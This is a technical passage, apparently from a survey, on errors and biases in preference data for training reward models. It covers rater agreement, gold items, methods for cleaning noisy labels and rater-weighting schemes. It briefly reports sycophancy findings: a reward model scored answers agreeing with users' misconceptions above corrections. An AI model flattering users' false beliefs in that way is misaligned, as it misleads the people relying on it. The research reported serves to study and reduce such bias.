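Published preference datasets vary widely. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement of nearly 80% between people on 300 samples, against a range of 60–75% that it gives for comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two widely used datasets:

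| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Pairs on which raters preferred different answers | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The percentages exclude pairs that every rater judged to be tied or only slightly different. The weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "much better" against "much worse" counts more than "slightly better" against a tie. MultiPref raters compared the answers directly, while HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer separately, which may partly explain the difference between the datasets.

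AI judges agree with each other more than people do. Their agreement rate was above 90% in *TaP* and 82% in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. Higher agreement doesn't make them more accurate, since judges with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### Estimating the flip rate

Under strong assumptions, agreement gives an estimate of the flip rate ε, the share of comparisons recorded the wrong way round. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that each rater errs independently with probability ε on every pair. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

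$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree on 73% of pairs, the square root is 0.68 and ε is about 0.16. Agreement of 80% gives an ε of 0.11, and 60% gives 0.28. The formula applies only to two-way choices. It has no solution for the 44% agreement on research ideas, because raters could also call a tie.

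Real ratings rarely meet the assumptions. Here are three sets of ratings that all show 73% agreement:

| How the ratings arise | Estimated flip rate | True flip rate | Pairs that split four raters 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters err independently on 16% of pairs | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Half the pairs are toss-ups, and raters err independently on 2% of the rest | 16% | 2% of pairs with a better answer | 19% |
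| All raters err on the same 10% of pairs, and independently on 18% of the rest | 16% | 26% | 12% |

In the second set, nearly all the disagreement comes from pairs in which neither answer is better. A developer who expected 16% of the comparisons to be mistaken would find few to correct. In the third set, the estimate leaves out more than a third of the errors, because raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

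Having four raters judge each pair can reveal toss-ups, which produce many more even splits. Three raters are too few. Whenever three people disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one pair of them agrees, so the share of unanimous verdicts follows from the agreement rate and adds no information. Four raters hardly help with shared errors, because the difference between 11% and 12% is too small to detect in most datasets. Detecting those errors requires someone who knows the right answer.

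### Items with known answers

A gold label is a judgment that experts or careful checking have established as correct. Mixing items with gold labels into raters' work shows how often they are wrong, including on items that all of them get wrong. The estimate needs a fair number of judgments, because even if raters get 16 of 100 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

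The items also have to contain the errors that matter. Many developers use easy "catch items" to check whether raters are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave 46 of 48 pairs of identical answers the highest similarity score. This shows that they were paying attention, but not that they could judge harder items.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed how large the difference can be. Their crowd workers passed more than 97% of the attention checks, in which one of the answers belonged to a different prompt. In a second experiment, five language models of that period wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound assertive or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the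 researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three styles, the crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive one, and the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample of 300 outputs covered five styles, or about 60 outputs each, which is too few to show reliably that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain. Both rates are for models from 2023.

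This was hard to detect from agreement statistics. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when one label is rare, and reported values from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Two raters who each flagged 5% of outputs at random would score about 0.90.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, built gold items from 266 common misconceptions. In each item, a user states a misconception, one answer corrects it with an explanation, and the other persuasively agrees with it. Five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between the answers. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction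 had no explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time, so its preference for corrections depended heavily on how well they were presented.

Gold items cannot reveal errors that the experts miss too, and they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. Developers can find other kinds by having experts recheck answers that raters called flawless.

### Features that sway raters

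Gold items show that raters are wrong, but they don't show why. One way to find out is to predict raters' choices from features of the answers. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 record which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features. They then fitted a logistic model:

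$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

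Six points are still enough for training at β = 0.1 to multiply the odds of the favoured feature by about 11.

A feature can predict raters' choices without causing them. An answer that shares the user's beliefs may also be warmer or more relevant in ways that none of the 23 features capture, and GPT-4's labels may be biased. Comparing two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature gives better evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used such counterfactual pairs to study flattery, verbosity and vagueness. Hosking and colleagues came close to this design with hidden style instructions, but their cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

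Keeping everything else equal is easier when the feature being tested is outside the answer. For *LLMAdBench*, people judged the same pairs of answers with and without a label identifying the advertising, so any systematic change in their preferences came from the label. Reversing the order of two answers tests in the same way whether people prefer one side of the screen.

Counterfactual pairs reveal only biases that a developer thought to test, and somebody still has to decide whether the feature is part of quality.

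### Differences between raters and over time

Grouping ratings by rater can reveal a person who clicks at random, always chooses the left side, or uses the scale differently from everyone else. Published data often lack the records needed to do this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that very few public datasets contain several ratings per item, and that MultiPref identifies its raters while HelpSteer2 does not.

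Removing inconsistent raters can change the result as well as its precision. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, but part of the pattern could come from the scale, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's demographics, politics or psychological traits, so developers probably can't screen for it when hiring.

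Ratings may also change with raters' working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who spend long periods under stress, for example reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. They report no measurements of raters to test this hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, with little from people who compare answers.

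Their model is simple. If a share f of ratings comes from people in this state, and the state changes the chance of preferring a validating answer by δ, the average preference moves by fδ. With illustrative values of 20% and 15 percentage points, it moves by 3 points. Ratings collected under shared conditions also carry less information than their number suggests. When people work in groups of n and their judgments within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of raters is

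$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate language models.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the time they have spent on distressing material.
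- Trained models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
- On those prompts, affected models offer much more validation than practical advice or referrals.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

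Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires companies' internal records. The other predictions could hold for different reasons, such as a company deliberately making its model warm. A developer with timestamps and rater identities could look for preferences that drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after the developer accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The proposed pilot study would test only whether software can reliably measure the validating style in three versions of one open model. An experiment that randomly assigned raters to distressing or neutral work, then had both groups judge the same pairs, would test the cause much more directly.

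### Telling errors from differences in values

Zhang and colleagues examined why raters disagreed by reading samples of disputed pairs and assigning one or more of ten causes to each. These were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
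| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not mistakes by raters. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Disagreement over length could also arise because some raters carelessly favor long answers and others do not.

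A combination of checks separates these explanations better than reading the answers alone:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A rater changes sides on repeats | A close call, no real preference, or carelessness | Record a tie or weak preference, and check the rater's catch items |
| Raters are each consistent but disagree with one another | Different values, or different readings of the instructions | Ask for reasons, clarify the instructions and collect new ratings |
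| Raters agree but experts contradict them | Shared bias, or an error they cannot detect | Get expert ratings or give raters more information |
| Choices follow a feature that shouldn't matter | Shared bias | Correct for the feature |

If consistent raters still disagree after the developer has clarified the instructions, their disagreement is more likely to reflect different values than mistakes. Treating the minority as mistaken then removes a real preference from the data. It can also remove the correct answer, for example when the only pharmacist among five raters is the only one who noticed a wrong dose.

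*Hidden Consensus* tried to measure how often choosing a single best answer leaves out others that people also find acceptable. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to prompts on contested local subjects. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer. One such disagreement is over the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

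The 79% is weak evidence of distinct valid views, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted more than one answer for about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants gave coherent local or cultural grounds for an answer that did not win. A reward model can also give two good answers similar scores, so it doesn't have to reject the runner-up. The loss occurs mostly when a small β turns a slight difference in score into a near certainty.

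### One reward or several

Ordinary reward models do not show where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two answers could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, using a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on MultiPref's majority votes got 0.46, and training it on every individual vote did not help. They then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score, matching the spread of raters' verdicts. This model got 0.62 and predicted preferences just as accurately. Detection is still weak, but a developer could use it to find pairs that need a closer look, or to optimize the policy less strongly on them.

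Training a separate reward for each group goes further. Suppose users divide 60 to 40 between blunt and gentle advice, as in the earlier example, and each user sticks to their group's preference 95% of the time. Blunt answers then win 59% of the pooled comparisons. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with an even mix gives blunt advice 97% of the time, so users get the style they would have chosen in about 59% of cases. Knowing which group each user belongs to, and using a separate policy for each group, raises that figure to 95%. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the group-aware methods that *Hidden Consensus* mentions, trains a single policy for whichever group it serves worst. In this example, that policy would use each style half the time, which is fairer to the minority but would give users the style they wanted in only 50% of cases.

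That knowledge is hard to obtain, and demographic groups are a poor substitute for it. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey in which 73% of young Malay respondents supported privileges based on ethnicity, so a model tailored to "Malay users" would misjudge about a quarter of them. Separate rewards also work better for style than for facts. If two groups hold different false beliefs about vaccines, rewarding each group's preferences would teach the model to tell each group what that group already believes. A single reward based on expert judgment is better there. Ghafouri and colleagues add that fitting a model to individual raters makes sense only if those raters' preferences are stable.

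Small groups also provide few ratings. The standard error of the estimated score gap between two styles is about 0.06 with 1,000 comparisons, but about 0.29 with 50. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.29 multiplies the odds of one style by about 18, so a group's separate model could strongly favor a style when the group's members do not.

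## Checking, relabelling or discarding doubtful comparisons

To clean a dataset, a developer has to identify which comparisons are doubtful, not just estimate how many are wrong. The developer can then drop each doubtful comparison, reverse it so that the other answer wins, or send it back to a person. Choosing among these options can matter as much as finding the doubtful comparisons, because cleaning methods also flag comparisons that were right.

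### Finding doubtful comparisons

An AI judge can score both answers, and the developer flags the comparison if the rejected answer scores higher. A reward model does the same job more cheaply. The developer calculates the gap between its scores for the recorded winner and the recorded loser,

$$\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and flags comparisons with a negative or very small gap. A reward model trained on the dataset itself learns whatever pattern dominates there, so a negative gap marks a comparison that contradicts the rest. Some of these are misclicks. Others come from hard questions or from raters with unusual but genuine preferences, and the gap alone cannot tell them apart.

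A developer can filter comparisons with simple rules, without judging which answer is better. They might keep only prompts that touch on many topics, or drop pairs where seeing the prompt doesn't make the preferred answer easier to predict, since such an answer probably has little to do with the prompt.

### Why reversing is riskier than dropping

Reversing every comparison that an AI judge disputes amounts to replacing the raters' choices with the judge's. The error rate afterwards is the judge's own, however good the raters were. Dropping the disputed comparisons keeps only those on which raters and judge agree, which works well if they make their mistakes independently. For a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, the results are:

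| Flip rate before cleaning | Comparisons flagged | Flagged comparisons that are really wrong | Flip rate after dropping | Flip rate after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 17% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 30% | 38% | 63% | 9.7% | 20% |

At a flip rate of 10%, more than two thirds of the flagged comparisons had correct labels. Dropping the flagged comparisons loses this correct data but still lowers the error rate, whereas reversing their labels doubles it.

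Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) support the same conclusion. They flipped 5% or 10% of the comparisons, using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Two of the detectors found nearly every flip, but only 30–37% of one detector's flags and 18–22% of the other's were correct. After tuning on clean data, 83–94% of the flags from the paper's own method were correct. The tuned method still mostly gave suspect comparisons less weight instead of reversing them, because reversing a few correct comparisons did more harm than reversing a wrong one did good.

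A developer can make reversal safer by reserving it for the clearest cases. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used small trusted sets of 256 and 512 comparisons, and reversed a comparison only when three AI judges all called it wrong.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 data-cleaning methods by training a policy on each cleaned dataset. They first trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to imitate the preferred answers, and then applied DPO at β = 0.1. The four datasets ranged from about 8,700 to 160,800 training comparisons. People labelled Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people and AI together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF.

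A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average scores for the five detectors that Yeh and Li combined with both treatments. Scores for dropping are before the slash and scores for reversing are after it.

| Detector | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
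| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gaps | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All of six reward models | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of six reward models | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| How much the prompt helps predict each answer | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

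Discarding doubtful comparisons beat reversing their labels in 16 of the 20 pairings. Discarding those that most of the six reward models ranked the other way was the only one of the 13 cleaning methods that beat no cleaning on all four datasets. It also took fairly little compute, under six hours on four high-end GPUs for the largest dataset. Overall, cleaning raised the average score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

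The winning method also worked in most other settings. It raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and the four datasets. One of those algorithms was a version of DPO that keeps every comparison and is designed to tolerate random label errors, so cleaning can help even with such a loss. With four other base models, the method helped in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

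To see why reversing did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to these prompts were usually generic or invented, so the model could learn little from either order of preference. In some of the other comparisons, the rater had been right.

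That explanation also means that part of the gain was unrelated to wrong labels. On Anthropic-HH, keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most topics raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72, even though this rule does not depend on which answer won. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right comparisons, but the 13 methods did not include this control.

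Some other results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the comparisons that all six reward models ranked opposite to the label halved the score, while dropping a larger set that included them raised it by a third. Differences between training runs may explain some of this. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on the cleaned and uncleaned data on 200 prompts, but they counted ties as wins for the cleaned data, so even a model that had not improved could score above 50%.

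### Sending the hardest cases to people

When a cleaning method can't determine whether a label is right, a person may be able to. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to choose which pairs to show people. Their doubtful labels came from an AI judge, GPT-4o, which first labelled every pair. They trained a reward model on these labels and ranked the pairs by the gap Δ. They kept the AI labels on pairs with large positive gaps, reversed the labels on those with the most negative gaps without human review, and had people label the next-lowest pairs. In the next round, they trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the confident AI labels.

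Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, so it cannot reveal errors in those labels. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, and another AI judge compared their answers with those of the model before DPO:

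| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs humans labelled helped more than having them label the same number of random pairs. The method's advantage over using only human labels is small, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to removing noisy comparisons during training. Without any human labels, five rounds of the same procedure raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. The reward model could not correct errors in the AI labels using those labels alone.

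### The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied a similar combination of people and AI to 40 million public comparisons. Over 99% of them contained prompts or answers written by language models. The pipeline runs as follows:

1. **Building a gold set.** AI models describe each pair: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what a good answer would contain, and how to judge it. Human annotators correct the description and choose the better answer. They must use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They may consult AI assistants, but they make the final judgment themselves.
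2. **Finding the reward model's mistakes.** The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the gold set. For each gold pair it then retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice, it retrieves eight pairs when p is 0.5 or lower, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, otherwise. A gold pair with p = 0.6 brings in four new pairs, and one with p = 0.9 brings in one.
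3. **Labelling with human examples.** For each retrieved pair, several AI judges see up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each judge answers repeatedly, and the pipeline combines the answers within and then across judges. The new labels feed the next reward model. The team ran eight such rounds and accumulated about a million pairs.
4. **Filtering the rest automatically.** The team trains another reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A pair from the remaining tens of millions can pass if its recorded winner agrees with this model and also with either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the AI judges.

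The pipeline kept 26 million comparisons. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on it for about nine months, together producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total.

Liu and colleagues then tested how much the annotators' information mattered. In the first round of the pipeline, the same annotators worked on three subsets of the data under different conditions, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

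| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidelines and the AI-written description | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

These scores come from reward-model benchmarks, which test whether the model picks the best of several answers, not how a trained policy performs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could easily come from differences between the subsets, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The result fits the earlier point that some errors persist because raters lack information, though the experiment does not show whether search, the AI tools or the stricter procedure helped most.

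AI labels without human guidance added only 0.1 points in the same round. The finished reward models helped train better policies. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, against 34.4 with the better of two earlier reward models. That comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the annotators' tools contributed.

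Reversing labels in this pipeline helped more when the filtering had human guidance. After eight rounds on an earlier version of the data, the human-guided reward model scored 79.0, and adding the rejected comparisons in reversed order raised this to 83.0. When AI judges and a reward model did the filtering without human guidance, the same step raised the score only from 74.2 to 74.5. People who checked a sample of decisions agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two human-guided reward models together. They agreed with only 57% of those made by an older, off-the-shelf reward model, so the other 43% replaced the label people preferred. This difference probably explains much of the conflict with Yeh and Li's result, since their reversals relied on judges and reward models without human guidance.

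### Better labels or a better loss

Several teams have tried to improve reward models by changing the loss or the architecture. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The original Skywork model averaged 71.2 across seven benchmarks, and two later variants by other teams averaged 71.0 and 65.0. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues averaged 75.2 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

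This favours spending effort on the data, but the comparison was not controlled, because the models also differ in training data and starting model. A gap of 0.2 points also means little. Liu and colleagues limit the conclusion to that series of models.

### When the cleaner has biases of its own

AI judges are known to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models and AI judges preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

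Dropping comparisons on which the raters and the judge disagree can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two answers are equally good, and raters and the judge each choose the longer one 60% of the time, independently. Both choose it in 36% of cases and both reject it in 16%, so the longer answer wins 69% of the comparisons that remain. Dropping the others has squared the odds in favour of the longer answer, from 1.5 to 2.25. Training at β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of a long answer by about 3,300, compared with 58 if no comparisons were dropped.

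*WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on forum votes, shows how strongly a filter can shape the preferences a model learns. The researchers divided comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by whether an existing reward model agreed with the votes. Models trained on the comparisons where it agreed scored about 84–86% on the RewardBench benchmark. Models trained on the rest scored 16–20%, which means they usually preferred the answer the benchmark marks as worse. The paper concludes that the votes the existing model disagreed with express genuine preferences, which a filter would wrongly remove.

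The mirror image doesn't prove that, because it would also appear if the votes were random. The filter would still put the votes that matched its own preference in one pile and the rest in the other. A filter can therefore create a consistent preference from data that contain none. On votes from Quora, another question-and-answer site, the filter raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, and part of that gain may come from copying the filter's preferences. On StackExchange, which moderates answers more strictly, the score rose only from 84.4 to 84.9.

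A biased cleaner can also make the evaluation look better than it should. Yeh and Li's scoring model was not one of the six that voted on the comparisons, but according to Liu and colleagues, it is related to at least four of them through base models or training data. If these models share preferences, the scoring model will give high scores to data that the others cleaned. Yeh and Li did compare human verdicts with GPT-4o's on 50 prompts and found substantial agreement, which is somewhat reassuring.

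Human guidance appears to limit the problem. One benchmark includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was correct in 49.3% of these cases, and its successor in 86.5%.

### Protecting hard cases and minority views

Hard comparisons are difficult to protect from filtering because they look like mistakes. If a judge misses an error, it will flag the choice of a rater who noticed it. Close comparisons are also worth keeping. In *WorldPM*, reward models trained on pairs of forum answers separated by one or two votes did about as well on most benchmarks as those trained on pairs separated by more than ten.

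Minority preferences face the same risk, as Yeh and Li acknowledge, and so do Liu and colleagues. The Skywork annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs, followed set criteria for each one, and discarded pairs they could not decide. The benchmarks may not penalise this, since they also tend to contain pairs with a clear answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter to train a reward model for a minority group. It keeps the group's comparisons where a general reward model prefers the other response and drops the rest, leaving between a third and a half of the data. This preserves the group's distinctive preferences, but label errors also make up a larger share of the remaining comparisons, so these need checking.

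The choice of judge should also be checked. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four AI judges and warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to adjust a judge's confidence separately for different groups of answers, such as those written by models from the judge's own family. If the adjustment uses people's choices as its standard, any bias those people share will remain. For position bias, it is simpler to show the judge each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

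Human examples can introduce a bias too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge that was shown mostly acceptable answers as examples then accepted far too many answers, which inflated measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 percentage points. Examples that leaned towards rejection had no such effect, and balancing the examples removed the inflation. The judge accepted or rejected single answers, so the result may not carry over to comparisons. Still, a developer who guides a judge with gold pairs can easily make sure the longer answer doesn't win in most of them.

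Before training on the cleaned data, a developer should keep a copy of the original labels and compare how often the cleaner drops or reverses comparisons from different topics and groups of raters. People with the necessary tools or expertise should then check random samples of what it kept, dropped and reversed. Checking 100 reversals gives an estimate of the share that are correct, with a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a cleaner whose reversals are right 92% of the time from one whose reversals are right 57% of the time, but not to distinguish 57% from 50%.

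## Training on ratings with random errors and unequal raters

Cleaning never removes every error, and dropping comparisons loses information. A developer can instead keep all the comparisons and, during training, give accurate raters more weight than careless ones or modify the loss to cancel the average effect of random label errors. Both approaches rely on raters making their mistakes independently.

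### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and prefers answer A. Two others are each right 60% of the time, and both prefer B. A majority vote chooses B. But if the three err independently, and neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

so A is the better answer with probability 80%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote, in which a rater with accuracy η has weight ln(η/(1−η)). The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20, and the two 60% raters have 0.81 between them. It would take six raters of 60% accuracy, all in agreement, to outweigh the first. Over many pairs, the weighted vote of these three people is right 90% of the time and the simple majority only 79%.

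### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Developers rarely know how accurate each rater is. The classic way to estimate it without gold labels comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. Simplified to two-way comparisons, it works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Set each rater's accuracy to the share of their choices that match the provisional answers.
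3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is the better one, as in the example above.
4. Recalculate the accuracies from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

This alternation is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). It can work because accurate raters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do. With three raters who err independently, a formula shows this directly. If raters i and j agree on a share a_ij of pairs, then

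$$(2\eta_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

In the example, the best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives η₁ = 0.9. The same agreement rates would arise if the three raters were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so the developer has to assume raters are mostly better than chance.

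Shared errors defeat this estimate. Suppose the two weaker raters are still right 60% of the time, but they use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, on some or all of the pairs. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Pairs on which the weaker raters always choose alike | Their agreement with each other | Estimate for the best rater (truly 90%) | Estimate for each weaker rater (truly 60%) |
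|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| Half | 76% | 61% | 86% |
| All | 100% | 58% | 100% |

In the last row, the method would follow the two biased raters every time. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Including some gold items would expose the problem, because the two raters would get 40% of them wrong. A single accuracy figure also cannot describe a rater who judges well except when one answer is longer. Describing that rater requires a model with a separate bias parameter for each rater.

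The method would also give less weight to ratings from a person with unusual but genuine preferences, as it would to those from someone who clicked at random.

### Using the policy's predictions to judge labels

Many preference datasets contain one rating per pair, which leaves no agreement between raters to measure. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted the EM approach to such data by comparing each rating with the policy's own prediction. If the policy gives probability p to the recorded choice, and the rater's estimated accuracy is η, the probability that the record is right is

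$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The training loss gives weight w to the recorded choice and 1 − w to the opposite one. The rater's estimated accuracy then moves towards the average w of their ratings. For example, suppose the policy gives a recorded choice only a 20% chance. If the rater's estimated accuracy is 90%, w is 0.69 and training mostly follows the recorded choice. If it is 60%, w is 0.27 and training mostly reverses the choice.

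The policy acts as one more rater, and it can share a bias with the others. Cao and colleagues proved that the accuracy estimates converge to the true values if the policy's predictions already match the true preferences, which is the goal of training. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

They tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data identify 227 raters. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

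It is unclear how much of this gain came from telling raters apart. On other data with no rater identities, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's work, and the Mistral model's win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. Testing a single accuracy for all 227 MultiPref raters would have shown how much the separate accuracies added. The size of the gain also depends on the starting accuracy, which the developer must choose. The Mistral model reached 35.5% with a starting accuracy of 0.9, but only about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

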